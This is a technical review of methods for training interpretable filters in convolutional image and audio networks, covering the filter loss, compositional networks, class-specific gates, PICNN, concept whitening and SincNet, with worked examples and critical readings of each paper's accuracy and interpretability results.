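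The gain in location is smaller in practical terms than the table might suggest. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size VGG-16 normally uses, an instability of 0.139 corresponds to 44 pixels and one of 0.096 to 30 pixels. The peak still moves by about a tenth of the diagonal relative to the landmarks. (An early version of the first paper by Zhang and colleagues gives values about 1.4 times as high for ordinary and modified networks alike, so the relative gains are the same.)

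### The effect on accuracy

All the modified networks that recognize a single animal are less accurate than the ordinary ones:

| Network | VOC Part | ILSVRC Part | CUB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 95.40% → 93.93% | 96.28% → 95.38% | 95.59% → 95.35% |
| VGG-16 | 98.66% → 95.39% | 98.58% → 96.67% | 98.91% → 96.51% |
| VGG-M | 96.82% → 94.17% | 97.34% → 95.77% | 97.34% → 96.03% |
| VGG-S | 97.74% → 95.47% | 97.62% → 95.64% | 97.24% → 95.82% |

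The losses in accuracy range from 0.24 to 3.27 percentage points. The ordinary networks made so few mistakes that even a small loss can multiply their error rate. On VOC Part, the error rate of VGG-16 more than tripled, from 1.34% to 4.61%.

Networks that distinguish several animals became more accurate instead. Zhang and colleagues trained some of them with a softmax, so that the network chooses one animal, and others to give a separate yes or no for each animal:

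| Network | Six animals, one choice | Six animals, yes or no | Thirty animals, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 89.71% → 91.60% | 97.97% → 98.50% | not reported |
| VGG-M | 81.93% → 88.03% | 93.88% → 96.19% | 96.73% → 97.99% |
| VGG-S | 78.15% → 86.13% | 94.05% → 96.78% | 96.98% → 98.72% |

The yes-or-no figures make the networks look more accurate than they are because they are averages over all the answers for an image. If each image shows one of 30 animals, a network that always answers "no" is right 96.67% of the time. The ordinary VGG-M scored 96.73%, which is hardly better, so it is a weak baseline. The figures for a single choice are more informative.

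Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to their filters encoding parts of particular animals rather than the noise in random images. The gains may also come from the modified networks having one more convolutional layer than the ordinary networks in these tables. Zhang and colleagues report no accuracy for an ordinary network with the same additional layer.

The researchers built networks with an ordinary extra layer, but reported only their location instability. In the six-animal VGG-16 with a single choice, instability fell from 0.142 to 0.099 with the extra layer and to 0.075 in the modified network, so the extra layer alone achieved 64% of the improvement. The shares were 60% for VGG-M and 70% for VGG-S, but only 8% to 33% in the networks for a single VOC Part animal. The extra layer thus had a large effect on the filters in the networks whose accuracy rose the most. It may have raised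 their accuracy too, so the gains in the table aren't good evidence that interpretable filters improve classification.

The same gap affects the drops in accuracy for the single-animal networks. The mask and the loss lowered accuracy by more than the table shows if the extra layer by itself helped these networks, and by less if it hurt them, for instance because there were too few pictures to train its 2.4 million new weights.

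### Separating the loss from the mask

The extended paper includes networks with the mask layer but without the filter loss. For location instability on VOC Part, the comparison is:

| Network | Ordinary | Ordinary with extra layer | Mask only | Mask and loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.140 | 0.136 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| VGG-16 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| VGG-M | 0.141 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
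| VGG-S | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.090 | 0.089 |

Adding the filter loss changes the result by at most 0.002, and slightly worsens it for VGG-16. Almost all of the improvement on this measure comes from the mask and the extra layer, although the filter loss is the part of the method with the mathematical justification.

The loss does have a clear effect on the responses before masking. Zhang and colleagues define the purity of a layer's responses as the share of their total that lies within the area the mask keeps. If a filter's responses add up to 100 and 57 of this is close to the peak, its purity is 0.57. The table also gives the accuracy of the same kinds of network, apparently for VOC Part in the case without the loss:

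| Network | Purity, mask only | Purity, mask and loss | Accuracy, mask only | Accuracy, mask and loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | not reported | not reported | 93.98% | 93.93% |
| VGG-16 | 0.370 | 0.566 | 97.02% | 95.39% |
| VGG-M | 0.253 | 0.465 | 93.13% | 94.17% |
| VGG-S | 0.217 | 0.406 | 93.83% | 95.47% |

Purity rises by half in VGG-16 and nearly doubles in the other two networks. This is expected because the loss penalizes responses far from the peak, and purity measures how few of them there are. The increase confirms that the training worked as intended, but not that the peak falls on the same part each time. Even with the loss, the mask still removes 43% of the response in VGG-16, so these filters don't respond only to one place.

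The loss did not consistently reduce accuracy. It lowered accuracy by 1.6 points in VGG-16 and raised it by 1.6 points in VGG-S. Most of the drop in accuracy in the modified networks came from adding the mask and the extra layer, except in VGG-16, where the loss caused half of the drop.

Zhang and colleagues also compared filters one layer further down, in the first of the two layers with a mask. Here the loss did reduce location instability:

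| VGG-16, first masked layer | Ordinary | Mask only | Mask and loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC Part | 0.139 | 0.134 | 0.126 |
| ILSVRC Part | 0.142 | 0.136 | 0.118 |

The way the mask works suggests why the two layers differ. A mask is centred on a feature map's strongest response, so it can't move that map's peak, and location instability depends only on the peak. The mask can therefore affect instability only indirectly, by changing how the filters train or what the next layer receives. The first masked layer receives ordinary feature maps, so the mask has little effect on its instability and the loss can help reduce it. The layer above receives maps that already have a single peak each, so its own peaks become stable with or without the loss.

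### Scoring filters after masking

Part interpretability depends on the mask much more directly. Zhang and colleagues calculate it from the masked feature maps, and an ordinary network has no mask. Suppose a filter's region in a picture of a cat covers 120 of the labelled head's 400 pixels and 280 pixels elsewhere. The intersection over union is 120 ÷ 680, or 0.18, which is not a match. If the mask removes the 280 pixels, the score becomes 120 ÷ 400, or 0.30, and the filter counts as a head detector in this picture even though its weights haven't changed.

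A good argument for scoring filters this way is that the mask is a permanent part of the network, so later layers never receive the responses it removes. The masked map is therefore what the classifier uses. But the removed responses still have some influence, because they compete for the peak. If the response to the cat's leg becomes slightly stronger than the response to its head, the mask moves to the leg, and the next layer receives the leg response instead of the head response.

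The rise in VGG-16's part interpretability from 0.495 to 0.770 shows that each filter's masked output matches a part more often. It doesn't show how far the filters themselves have learned to detect parts, because Zhang and colleagues don't report this score before masking, with the mask alone, or with an ordinary extra layer.

Two other results are less open to this objection because they use only the height of the peak. The first is the best evidence that the loss ties filters to categories. In a VGG-16 trained with the filter loss to give yes-or-no answers for the six animals, a filter's peak averaged 949 on its own animal and 82 on the others, a ratio of about 12. Without the loss, the averages were 40.5 and 12.9, a ratio of about 3. The ratio was higher with the loss in all six combinations of network and training method, though in VGG-S with yes-or-no answers it rose only from 2.3 to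 3.1.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well a single filter could tell birds from random pictures by its peak activation, using the threshold that gave the highest accuracy. The average accuracy over all filters rose from 72.1% to 82.4% in VGG-16, from 69.9% to 80.2% in VGG-M and from 68.7% to 75.1% in AlexNet. The networks as a whole nevertheless became slightly worse at the same task. Perhaps the filters duplicate one another more than before, or the mask removes evidence that ordinary filters could have combined.

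### The parts that the filters detect

The method doesn't name the part each filter detects. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *PICNN*, object that people still need a post-hoc method to find out what each filter represents. Zhang and colleagues labelled filters by hand in the networks that recognize one animal from VOC Part. In the cat network, 56% of the filters they labelled responded to the eyes and 33% to the nose and mouth. In the bird network, 37% responded to the torso, 21% to the neck and 19% to the head. In the horse network, 75% responded to the torso.

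These shares only partly support the extended paper's statement that the networks usually encode heads, the most distinctive part of most animals. The statement holds for cats and, less clearly, for cows. The percentages are all multiples of 1/52, so Zhang and colleagues seem to have labelled 52 filters per network, although the layer has several hundred. They don't explain how they chose the 52.

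Once the filters have names, a person can use them to examine the network's mistakes. In pictures that a VGG-16 wrongly classified as containing an animal, Zhang and colleagues marked the regions where its filters wrongly detected particular parts. They used a separate method to calculate how much each part contributed to an answer. They present both as examples and don't test whether the explanations helped anyone.

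### Restrictions of the method

The number of filters in a layer limits the number of categories, because each filter belongs to one category. A layer of 512 filters has about 85 per category if there are six categories and 17 if there are 30. With the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, it would have about one filter for every two categories. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy might then fall unless the layer were much larger, and they tested no more than 30 categories.

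The method also assumes that each image contains a single object. If an image shows two cats, a filter for cat heads should respond to both heads, but the loss penalizes the second response and the mask removes it. Cropping the images avoids this problem in the single-animal experiments, but a street scene with several cars and pedestrians would violate the assumption.

Zhang and colleagues did not test the method on residual networks. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), one of whom worked on the original method, later applied it to a ResNet-18 in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*. Accuracy for single animals from VOC Part fell from 97.77% to 93.30%, tripling the error, and the loss was larger than for any of the original four networks. DenseNet-121, which also has connections that skip layers, lost less accuracy, going from 98.29% to 96.55%.

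The modified networks were also somewhat easier to fool with adversarial attacks, which make small, calculated changes to an image so that the network gives a wrong answer. On pictures of birds, the average change needed was 20% smaller for the modified VGG-M than for the ordinary one, 13% smaller for VGG-S and 4% smaller for VGG-16. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the modified networks rely on object parts and neglect textures, but did not test this explanation. The differences are small compared with the variation between images, and for VGG-16 the result may be due to chance.

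Finally, the templates restrict what a filter can represent. A single compact peak suits an eye or a head, but not fur, sky or a long, thin shape. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the loss only in the last layers and say it is unsuitable for textures. Shen and colleagues describe the parts the method can capture as "ball-like areas", and found that the filters together often covered only a small portion of the image. Their successor method drops the assumption of a single peak. A 2025 survey by Ji and colleagues still cites the original method, along with this successor, as an example of interpretable filters.

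## Training filters for single classes, shared regions or labelled concepts

The filter loss suits only compact object parts, and people still have to name the filters. Later methods changed what filters are trained to represent. Compositional networks train groups of filters to respond to the same region, whatever its shape. Class-specific gates and PICNN assign filters to whole classes. Concept whitening uses labelled examples of the concepts a person wants to find in the network.

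### Groups of filters for the same region

Instead of comparing feature maps with a template, Shen and colleagues compare filters with one another. For every pair of filters, they calculate the correlation ρ between the two sets of feature maps over the training images. It runs from −1 to 1, and they add 1 so that the similarity is never negative:

s_ij = ρ_ij + 1

They divide the filters of a late layer into groups and add a penalty to the training:

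Loss = −Σ (S_within ÷ S_all), summed over the groups

S_within is the total similarity among the filters of a group, and S_all is the total similarity between those filters and all filters in the layer. Suppose a layer has four filters, of which 1 and 2 respond to heads and 3 and 4 to sky. The correlation is 0.8 within each pair and −0.2 between filters from different pairs, and each filter has a correlation of 1 with itself:

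| Groups | S_within per group | S_all per group | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, 3 and 4 | 7.6 | 10.8 | −1.41 |
| 1 and 3, 2 and 4 | 5.6 | 10.8 | −1.04 |

The loss is lower when the two head filters share a group. Training can reduce it further by making the head filters more alike and less like the sky filters. If the correlations changed to 0.9 and −0.6, the loss would be −1.66. Finding the best groups for fixed weights is the same problem as spectral clustering, a standard technique for grouping items by similarity. Shen and colleagues therefore alternate between updating the weights in one pass through the training images and regrouping the filters once.

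This removes the restriction to ball-shaped parts because the loss does not depend on shape. Two filters are similar if they respond at the same positions in the same images, whether those positions form an eye, a whole body or the background. A person still has to look at the regions and name them, since the loss has no information about meaning. But there are fewer regions to name, because Shen and colleagues used five groups for most single-category networks and 16 for networks that classify faces by their attributes.

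This method deliberately trains the filters in each group to do nearly the same thing, producing the kind of near-copies that pruning is meant to remove. Shen and colleagues argue that having several near-copies confirms what each one represents, and that the small differences between them capture variations of the same part.

For networks that distinguish several animals, a second penalty ties the groups to classes by comparing how active each group is on different images. If two groups have average responses of 3 and 0 on one picture of a cat and 2 and 0 on another, the similarity of the pictures is 3 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 6. A picture of a cow with responses of 0 and 4 has a similarity of 0 to both. Training raises the similarity between images of the same class relative to the similarity between all images.

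The table shows the accuracy of ordinary networks and of the compositional networks that Shen and colleagues trained from them:

| Network | One VOC animal | Birds (CUB200) | Six VOC animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 97.07% → 96.29% | 99.76% → 99.41% | 87.51% → 86.37% |
| VGG-16 | 98.66% → 97.12% | 99.86% → 99.27% | 89.71% → 87.51% |
| ResNet-18 | 97.77% → 96.90% | 99.81% → 98.49% | not reported |
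| ResNet-50 | 97.88% → 97.30% | 99.88% → 99.27% | not reported |
| DenseNet-121 | 98.29% → 97.52% | 99.92% → 98.83% | 91.28% → 91.75% |
| DenseNet-161 | 98.70% → 98.14% | 99.96% → 99.61% | 93.48% → 92.66% |

The method works much better on residual networks than the filter loss does. On single VOC animals, ResNet-18's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with the method and by 4.5 with the filter loss. But Shen and colleagues tested residual networks only on single-category tasks. On birds, ResNet-18's accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which meant eight times as many errors because the ordinary network made so few. On faces, accuracy changed by less than 0.6 points in either direction.

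To measure interpretability, Shen and colleagues calculate what share of a filter's region falls on each labelled part, counting the background as a part, and take the entropy of these shares. They call this entropy the filter's inconsistency. A filter with 90% of its region on heads and 10% on torsos has an inconsistency of 0.47 bits, while one whose region is spread evenly over four parts has 2 bits. They also measure diversity, the share of an image's pixels that each lie within the regions of at least a fifth of the filters. Larger regions tend to raise both numbers, so Shen and colleagues compared networks at equal diversity. The compositional networks were more consistent than both the ordinary networks and those with the filter loss.

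The ordinary networks did little better than feature maps shuffled at random between images. Network Dissection finds many concept detectors in such networks, but it requires only a small overlap between a filter's region and one concept, while the entropy rises with every part of the region that falls elsewhere. A weakness of the entropy is that it gives a perfect score to a filter that responds only to the background.

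### Gates that assign filters to classes

Liang and colleagues were less concerned with the part a filter detects than with the classes it serves. Along with the network, they train a gate matrix, which has a row for each class and a column for each filter in the last convolutional layer. Its entries run from 0 (closed) to 1 (open). During part of the training, the network multiplies every feature map by the entry for the image's class, so that only the filters assigned to that class can influence the answer. An invented matrix for three classes and four filters might look like this:

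| | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 | Filter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Filter 3 responds to both cats and dogs, perhaps because it detects fur. Suppose the average responses to a photograph of a cat are 5, 1, 4 and 2, which the gates in the cat row turn into 5, 0, 3.2 and 0. Suppose also that the score for "cat" is filter 1 plus half of filter 3, the score for "dog" is filter 2 plus half of filter 3, and the score for "car" is filter 4. The three scores are 7, 3 and 2 without the gates and 6.6, 1.6 and 0 with them, so "cat" scores highest either way. A network that recognized the cat mainly by filter 4 would fail to recognize it with the gates. Training would then either make the network rely on filters 1 and 3 for cats or open the cat's gate for filter 4.

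The objective combines the classification loss of the standard path, without gates, with that of the gated path and a sparsity penalty:

Loss = E_standard + λ₁ × E_gated + λ₂ × max(0, ΣG − g)

ΣG is the sum of all the gates and g is a budget. The gates in the example add up to 4.8, so they exceed a budget of 4 by 0.8. The fur filter stays open for cats only if this improves classification enough. The largest entry in each column must be 1, so every filter has at least one class. If a training step changes the column of filter 3 to 0.9, 1.2 and 0, the algorithm divides it by 1.2 and gets 0.75, 1 and 0.

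Liang and colleagues first required each filter to belong to exactly one class. They relaxed this requirement because similar classes often share features and because training adjusts values gradually, which doesn't work for gates that must be fully open or fully closed. They also found it hard to train both paths at once, since the closed gates weaken the training signal, so the two paths take turns. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the gated path is active in one of every three passes through the data.

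After training, the network runs without gates. It has to, because choosing the right row of the matrix would require knowing the class of the image. The accuracies below are therefore those of the standard path:

| Images | Network | Classes | Filters in the layer | Ordinary | Trained with gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 10 | 64 | 91.69% | 91.92% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 1,000 | 512 | 69.76% | 67.84% |
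| VOC animals | ResNet-152 | 6 | 2,048 | 84.47% | 85.18% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the gates don't sacrifice accuracy, but the loss of 1.9 points on ImageNet is too large to be chance. The two gains are small and could be due to chance. On the VOC animals, the difference is 12 of 1,700 test images, and the researchers also froze more layers in the gated network than in the ordinary one.

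### The mutual information score

Liang and colleagues tested whether the filters had become class-specific by taking each filter's highest mutual information with any class and averaging these values over the layer. If the highest values for three filters are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the layer's mutual information score is 0.20. The software they used gives the score in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

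The highest possible score is lower when there are more classes, because each class is rarer and leaves less uncertainty for a filter to remove. The maximum is 0.33 for ten equally common classes, 0.03 for 200 and 0.008 for 1,000. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the score rose from 0.112 (about a third of the maximum) in the ordinary network to 0.160 (about half) in the gated one.

For ImageNet, Liang and colleagues report a rise from 0.551 to 0.626, which is far above the limit for 1,000 classes. They may have compared each class with an equally large sample of other images, which would raise the limit to 0.69, but they don't describe doing so. The ImageNet scores are therefore useful only for comparing the two networks.

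### Removing the filters of one class

A filter could carry much information about a class without the network depending on it. Liang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by removing filters associated with planes from two networks. The network trained with gates failed to recognize planes after losing all filters whose gate for planes was above 0.5. The ordinary network still recognized planes after losing the 10% of filters that responded most strongly to them. Both networks probably lost a similar number of filters, since 10% of the layer is about six filters, and in a count over 20 gated networks each class typically had about six filters to itself.

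In an ordinary network, a filter's low CAR score is hard to interpret because other filters may substitute for it when it is deleted. Class-specific filters have few substitutes, so deleting the filters of a class shows directly what the class depends on. The lack of substitutes also makes the network more fragile.

If a filter responds to only one class, its feature map should also show where the object is. Liang and colleagues measured this on the VOC animals by the intersection over union between a filter's region and the animal's outline. For cats, the average for a single filter rose from 0.38 to 0.47, and the score for maps that combine all filters rose from 0.37 to 0.40. They report improvements for almost all classes. The pictures were cropped to the animal, which makes a moderate score easy to reach. If a cat covers 60% of its picture, a region placed at random over 30% of the picture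 would score about 0.25.

Class-specific filters also helped to detect adversarial images. Liang and colleagues trained a separate classifier to tell normal images from attacked ones using the network's responses in all layers. With 2,000 training images per class, the filters lowered its error rate from 4.2% to 3.8%, from 4.1% to 3.3% and from 6.5% to 5.9% for three kinds of attack. Two other attacks, which don't need access to the weights, succeeded in 14% and 15% of cases against the ordinary network and in 2% against the gated one. The filter loss had, if anything, the opposite effect, so interpretable filters don't always make a network more resistant to attacks.

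### Choosing filters by chance

Guo and colleagues kept the two paths but replaced the gates with probabilities. Their matrix contains the probability p that a given filter belongs to the cluster of a given class. For every training image, PICNN uses Bernoulli sampling to assign each filter a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise, then switches off the filters assigned a 0 in the second path. Both paths use the same final classifier, and training minimizes the sum of their classification losses, with the second path's loss given twice the weight.

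Random draws normally prevent this kind of training, which needs to know how the loss would change if p rose a little. A draw doesn't change smoothly with p, since it is either 0 or 1. Guo and colleagues get around this by reparameterisation, which means writing the draw in a different form:

z = p + η, where η = 1 − p if p ≥ ε, and η = −p otherwise

Here ε is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose p is 0.7. If ε is 0.4, then η is 0.3 and z is 1, so the filter stays on. If ε is 0.9, then η is −0.7 and z is 0, so the filter is off. The filter is therefore on in 70% of draws, matching p. During training, the method treats η as a constant, so any change in p counts as an equal change in z. If increasing z would lower the loss, training raises p.

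This is an approximation, because η depends on p. It gives the correct average change only if the loss changes linearly as the filter goes from off to on. Guo and colleagues prove that z has the right probabilities, but this doesn't show that the training signal is right. They reject the older Gumbel-Softmax technique because it is biased, but their own method is generally biased too.

A second difficulty is that the draw can reveal the correct class. If only filters 1 and 2 stay on for cats, the classifier can learn to answer "cat" whenever all the other filters are off, regardless of what filters 1 and 2 detect. When Guo and colleagues chose the row of the matrix by the true class, the loss of the second path quickly fell to zero. They now draw a class from the first path's prediction and use the row for that class. This reduces the leak, but the prediction matches the true class more often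 as the network improves.

PICNN has no sparsity penalty, so setting every probability to 1 would make the two paths identical but would not in itself raise the loss. Filters seem to specialize because switching off the filters of other classes in the second path makes the right answer more certain.

### Accuracy with and without a class's own filters

Guo and colleagues measured accuracy with all filters, with only the filters in the class's own cluster, and with all filters except those. They also trained the earlier methods again. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the ordinary network has random clusters:

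| Network | All filters | Only the class's filters | All other filters | Mutual information score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 58.8% | 95.0% | 0.191 |
| Compositional | 95.5% | not applicable | not applicable | 0.067 |
| Class-specific gates | 83.0% | 50.5% | 65.9% | 0.132 |
| PICNN | 95.1% | 94.8% | 33.3% | 0.243 |

In PICNN, a class's own filters are almost sufficient to recognize it, and the other filters do badly without them. The second finding is stronger. If the test chooses clusters by the network's own prediction, as the training does, the choice already reveals that prediction to the classifier, which may account for part of the 94.8%. Replacing the sampling with Gumbel-Softmax hardly changed the first two accuracies, but the other filters then still reached 91.0%, so the original sampling produced more specialized filters despite any bias.

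The results for the gates contradict those of Liang and colleagues. In their test on CIFAR-10, the gates left accuracy unchanged and raised the mutual information score. In Guo and colleagues' test, accuracy fell by 12 points and the score was lower than in the ordinary network. The two tests used different networks, and researchers who rerun a competing method may not find its best settings. On the other two small datasets that Guo and colleagues tried, the gates lowered accuracy by less than one point, but the score was again lower than in the ordinary network. The benefit of the gates is therefore less certain than the original results suggest.

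The compositional network has the lowest score, although its filters were the most consistent in the tests by Shen and colleagues. Both results can hold because the two papers measure different kinds of interpretability. A filter that always responds to sky, for example, is consistent but does little to identify the class.

PICNN was more accurate than the ordinary network in 10 of 18 comparisons, which covered six types of convolutional network and three small image datasets. Its accuracy ranged from 1.7 points lower to 3.7 points higher. Guo and colleagues reported that the method added no more than 5% to computing time. They also applied it to a vision transformer, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80.2% with PICNN and 79.9% without it.

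The cost appears when there are more classes:

| Images | Classes | Ordinary ResNet-18 | PICNN | PICNN without the class's filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.2% | 95.1% | 33.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 75.5% | 72.4% | 13.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 61.9% | 55.5% | 8.2% |

Guo and colleagues describe PICNN's accuracy as higher than or comparable to that of ordinary networks, which doesn't fit a loss of 6.4 points on 200 classes. The table doesn't show that the number of classes caused the loss, because the collections also differ in difficulty and number of images per class. But if each class needs its own filters, we would expect the loss to grow with the number of classes. Other researchers have tested the effect of class selectivity on accuracy more directly by raising and lowering selectivity during training.

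### Axes for labelled concepts

In the methods so far, training determines what the filters detect, within certain limits. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) lets a person choose the concepts in advance. To study how a network uses the concepts "bed" and "aeroplane", for example, the person collects example pictures of both, and the method reserves one output of a layer for each concept.

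Concept whitening replaces a batch normalization layer, which many networks use to shift and scale each feature map so that its values have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The replacement does the same and also removes the correlations between feature maps, an operation known as whitening. It then rotates the result:

z′ = Qᵀ W (z − μ)

Here z contains the responses of all filters at one position, μ is their average, W is the whitening matrix and Q is the rotation. Whitened values stay whitened after any rotation, so the method can choose the rotation that best aligns the axes with the concepts. It does this by maximizing the average value of each concept's example pictures on that concept's axis, while keeping all axes at right angles.

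Suppose a layer has only two feature maps. After whitening, pictures of aeroplanes average 0.6 on the first map and 0.8 on the second, while pictures of beds average −0.8 and 0.6. Neither map stands for either concept. If the first new axis points along (0.6, 0.8) and the second along (−0.8, 0.6), aeroplanes average 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1 on the first axis and 0 on the second, while beds average 0 and 1.

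Whitening and rotation consist only of subtractions and weighted sums, so one could merge them into the weights of the preceding filters. Each axis, which combines the responses of many filters, would then be the output of a single new filter.

Training again alternates between two goals. Most steps improve classification and leave the rotation alone. After every 20 batches of images, a step with the concept pictures adjusts the rotation and nothing else. The concept labels therefore never change the ordinary weights directly. They only determine how the method divides the layer's information among its axes, which may explain why the method costs so little accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested it on Places365, a collection of photographs in 365 classes of scene, such as bedrooms and airfields:

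| Network | Ordinary | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

They started from trained networks and needed only one more pass through the data. That extra pass could account for the two small gains. These results are for three concepts at a time. Going from three to nine concepts lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by less than half a point, and Chen and colleagues don't report accuracy for more than nine.

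### What concept labels add

The main benefit of the labels is that a person knows what an axis should mean before looking at any pictures. Chen and colleagues tested how well the axes matched their labels by ranking new pictures of 80 kinds of object. In 99% of random pairs, a picture of an aeroplane scored higher on the aeroplane axis in a late layer of ResNet-18 than a picture without one. The share was 97% for people and 91% for beds. Over 14 concepts, the axes were generally purer than the best single filter of an ordinary network, and purer than directions that other methods found in an ordinary network after training.

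The whitening step matters as much as the labels. In an ordinary ResNet-18, pictures of two different concepts were on average 0.94 times as similar to each other as pictures of the same concept. Training some of the feature maps to recognize the concepts, without whitening, lowered this ratio only to 0.85, whereas concept whitening lowered it to 0.35.

In early layers, the name of an axis can be misleading. In layer 2, the images that most strongly activated the aeroplane axis showed white or grey objects against blue, and a photograph of a blue bed ranked higher for aeroplanes than for beds. In later layers, it ranked higher for beds. The axis represents the closest approximation to an aeroplane available at each layer, which is useful for following the concept through the network as long as the reader doesn't take the label literally.

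Chen and colleagues also measured how much a class depends on a concept. They shuffled the values on the concept's axis between images and divided the new classification loss by the old one. If the loss rises from 0.50 to 0.75, the concept has an importance of 1.5. A value of 1 means the network doesn't use the axis. The aeroplane concept was important for recognizing airfields but not bedrooms.

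Chen and colleagues tested this measure with a collection of 9,058 images of skin lesions. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognize malignant lesions, with one axis for patients under 20 and another for lesions of at least 10 millimetres, because the collection had labels for these concepts. Accuracy, averaged over the two diagnoses, was 72.3%, compared with 71.7% for the ordinary network. The age axis had an importance of about 1, and the size axis was more important than roughly three quarters of the 512 axes. But the most important axis had no label. The images that activated it most strongly suggested that it responded to the borders of lesions, which doctors also consider important. To confirm this, a physician would have to label the borders in many images.

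Concept whitening thus explains only labelled concepts, and 510 of the 512 axes in this network were not assigned one. Its requirement that all axes be uncorrelated can also be too strict. Aeroplanes and sky usually appear together, so making their axes uncorrelated may distort at least one of them. Chen and colleagues suggest grouping concepts into topics and allowing correlations within a topic but not between topics.

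### Labels, number of classes and shared features

The table compares the four methods in the tests that their own developers ran:

| Method | Labels needed | Most classes tested | Change in accuracy at that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional network | Classes | 6 | −2.2 to +0.5 points |
| Class-specific gates | Classes | 1,000 | −1.9 points |
| PICNN | Classes | 200 | −6.4 points |
| Concept whitening | Classes, plus examples of each concept | 365 | −0.6 to +0.2 points |

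The three methods that need only class labels have trouble with many classes because they divide a fixed number of filters among the classes. Shen and colleagues kept to six animals for this reason. Liang and colleagues went up to 1,000 classes, but the average value in their gate matrix was 0.0016, so the gates of all 512 filters across all 1,000 classes added up to about 820. At least 150 of the classes therefore can't have had a single fully open gate. The network still recognized most images because it runs without gates after training, but the matrix is a poor guide to how it recognizes the classes that had no fully open gate.

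Concept whitening avoids this problem because the number of axes it reserves depends on the number of concepts, not the number of classes. A single axis for wheels could serve cars, buses and bicycles. However, the method needs example pictures of each concept. Chen and colleagues could use an existing set in which people had marked 80 kinds of object, but such sets don't exist for most specialized fields.

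How a method treats features shared between classes also affects how faithfully it describes the network. With the gates, classes can share a filter if the budget allows it, but only about four of 64 filters were shared in the CIFAR-10 networks. Liang and colleagues found that images the network misclassified often had features of two similar classes, such as cars and trucks, and they suspect that the shared filters caused the confusion. PICNN also allows sharing, because the probabilities for different classes are independent. On the six VOC animals, the filters outside a class's own cluster still reached an accuracy of 87.3% in EfficientNet-B0, but only 34.6% in VGG-11. So even with the same training method, similar animals can share many features in one network and hardly any in another.

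In their 2025 survey, Ji and colleagues list no interpretable-filter method newer than PICNN. They place concept whitening in a different family, which has grown much faster. Most of its newer members are concept bottleneck models, in which the network first estimates a set of concepts and then bases its answer on them. Some of these need less labelling because a language model proposes the concepts and a model trained on images and text matches them to pictures. Many also let a person correct a concept that the network got wrong and see how the answer changes. Ji and colleagues don't list this option for concept whitening.

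## Restricting filters to forms with a known meaning

Penalties such as the filter loss influence where and when a filter responds, but they don't restrict the form of its weights, so someone still has to work out which pattern the filter detects. A stricter approach limits the form of the filters in advance or keeps them close to a known family. A few numbers, such as the limits of a frequency band or the width and angle of a stripe, then describe each filter.

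### Frequency bands for sound

A sound recording is a long row of numbers, and a filter for sound is a shorter row that slides along it. Ordinary training sets each number in the filter separately. In *Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet*, Ravanelli and Bengio (2018) instead required every filter in the first layer to be a band-pass filter, which lets through frequencies between two limits and suppresses the rest.

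Such a filter is the difference between two low-pass filters. One passes everything below the upper limit f₂, and subtracting another that passes everything below the lower limit f₁ leaves the band in between. The weight n steps from the middle of the filter is:

g[n] = 2f₂ sinc(2πf₂n) − 2f₁ sinc(2πf₁n)

Here sinc(x) is sin(x) ÷ x, which equals 1 at x = 0, and each frequency is divided by the number of samples per second. With 16,000 samples per second, limits of 1,000 and 2,000 hertz become 0.0625 and 0.125. The weight is then 0.125 in the middle, −0.080 four samples away and 0 eight samples away. SincNet also shrinks the weights towards both ends so that the filter doesn't end abruptly.

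Training adjusts only f₁ and f₂. As *Acoustic Model Adaptation from Raw Waveforms with SincNet* (2019) points out, each filter therefore has two parameters regardless of its length. A set of 80 ordinary filters with 250 weights each has 20,000 parameters, while 80 SincNet filters have 160. Ravanelli and Bengio left out a parameter for each filter's strength because later layers can learn it. The two limits can start at values taken from the mel scale, which places more filters at low frequencies, where much of the information about a speaker's identity lies.

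*Interpretable Convolutional Filters with SincNet* (2018) compares these filters with those of an ordinary network trained to identify speakers, and describes SincNet's as more meaningful. The formula guarantees that they are meaningful in one sense, because "passes 1,000 to 2,000 hertz" describes a filter almost completely. But the formula doesn't explain what the network uses that band for, and the layers above the first have no restriction on their form.

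Using a formula to find filters doesn't have the same benefit as using one to define their shape. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning CNN Filters via Generalized Stein's Method*, estimate first-layer filters from images and the values to be predicted, without training the rest of the network. They write that this improves interpretability on brain scans. But when there are several filters, the method determines only which patterns they can form in combination. Filters A and B can form the same patterns as A + B and A − B, so no single estimated filter has a definite meaning.

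### Wavelets and the scattering transform

For images, the counterpart of a frequency band is a wavelet, a small patch of parallel ripples that fades out towards its border. It responds to stripes and edges of a matching width and angle. A family of wavelets contains the same patch at several sizes and rotations, so scale and orientation identify each filter.

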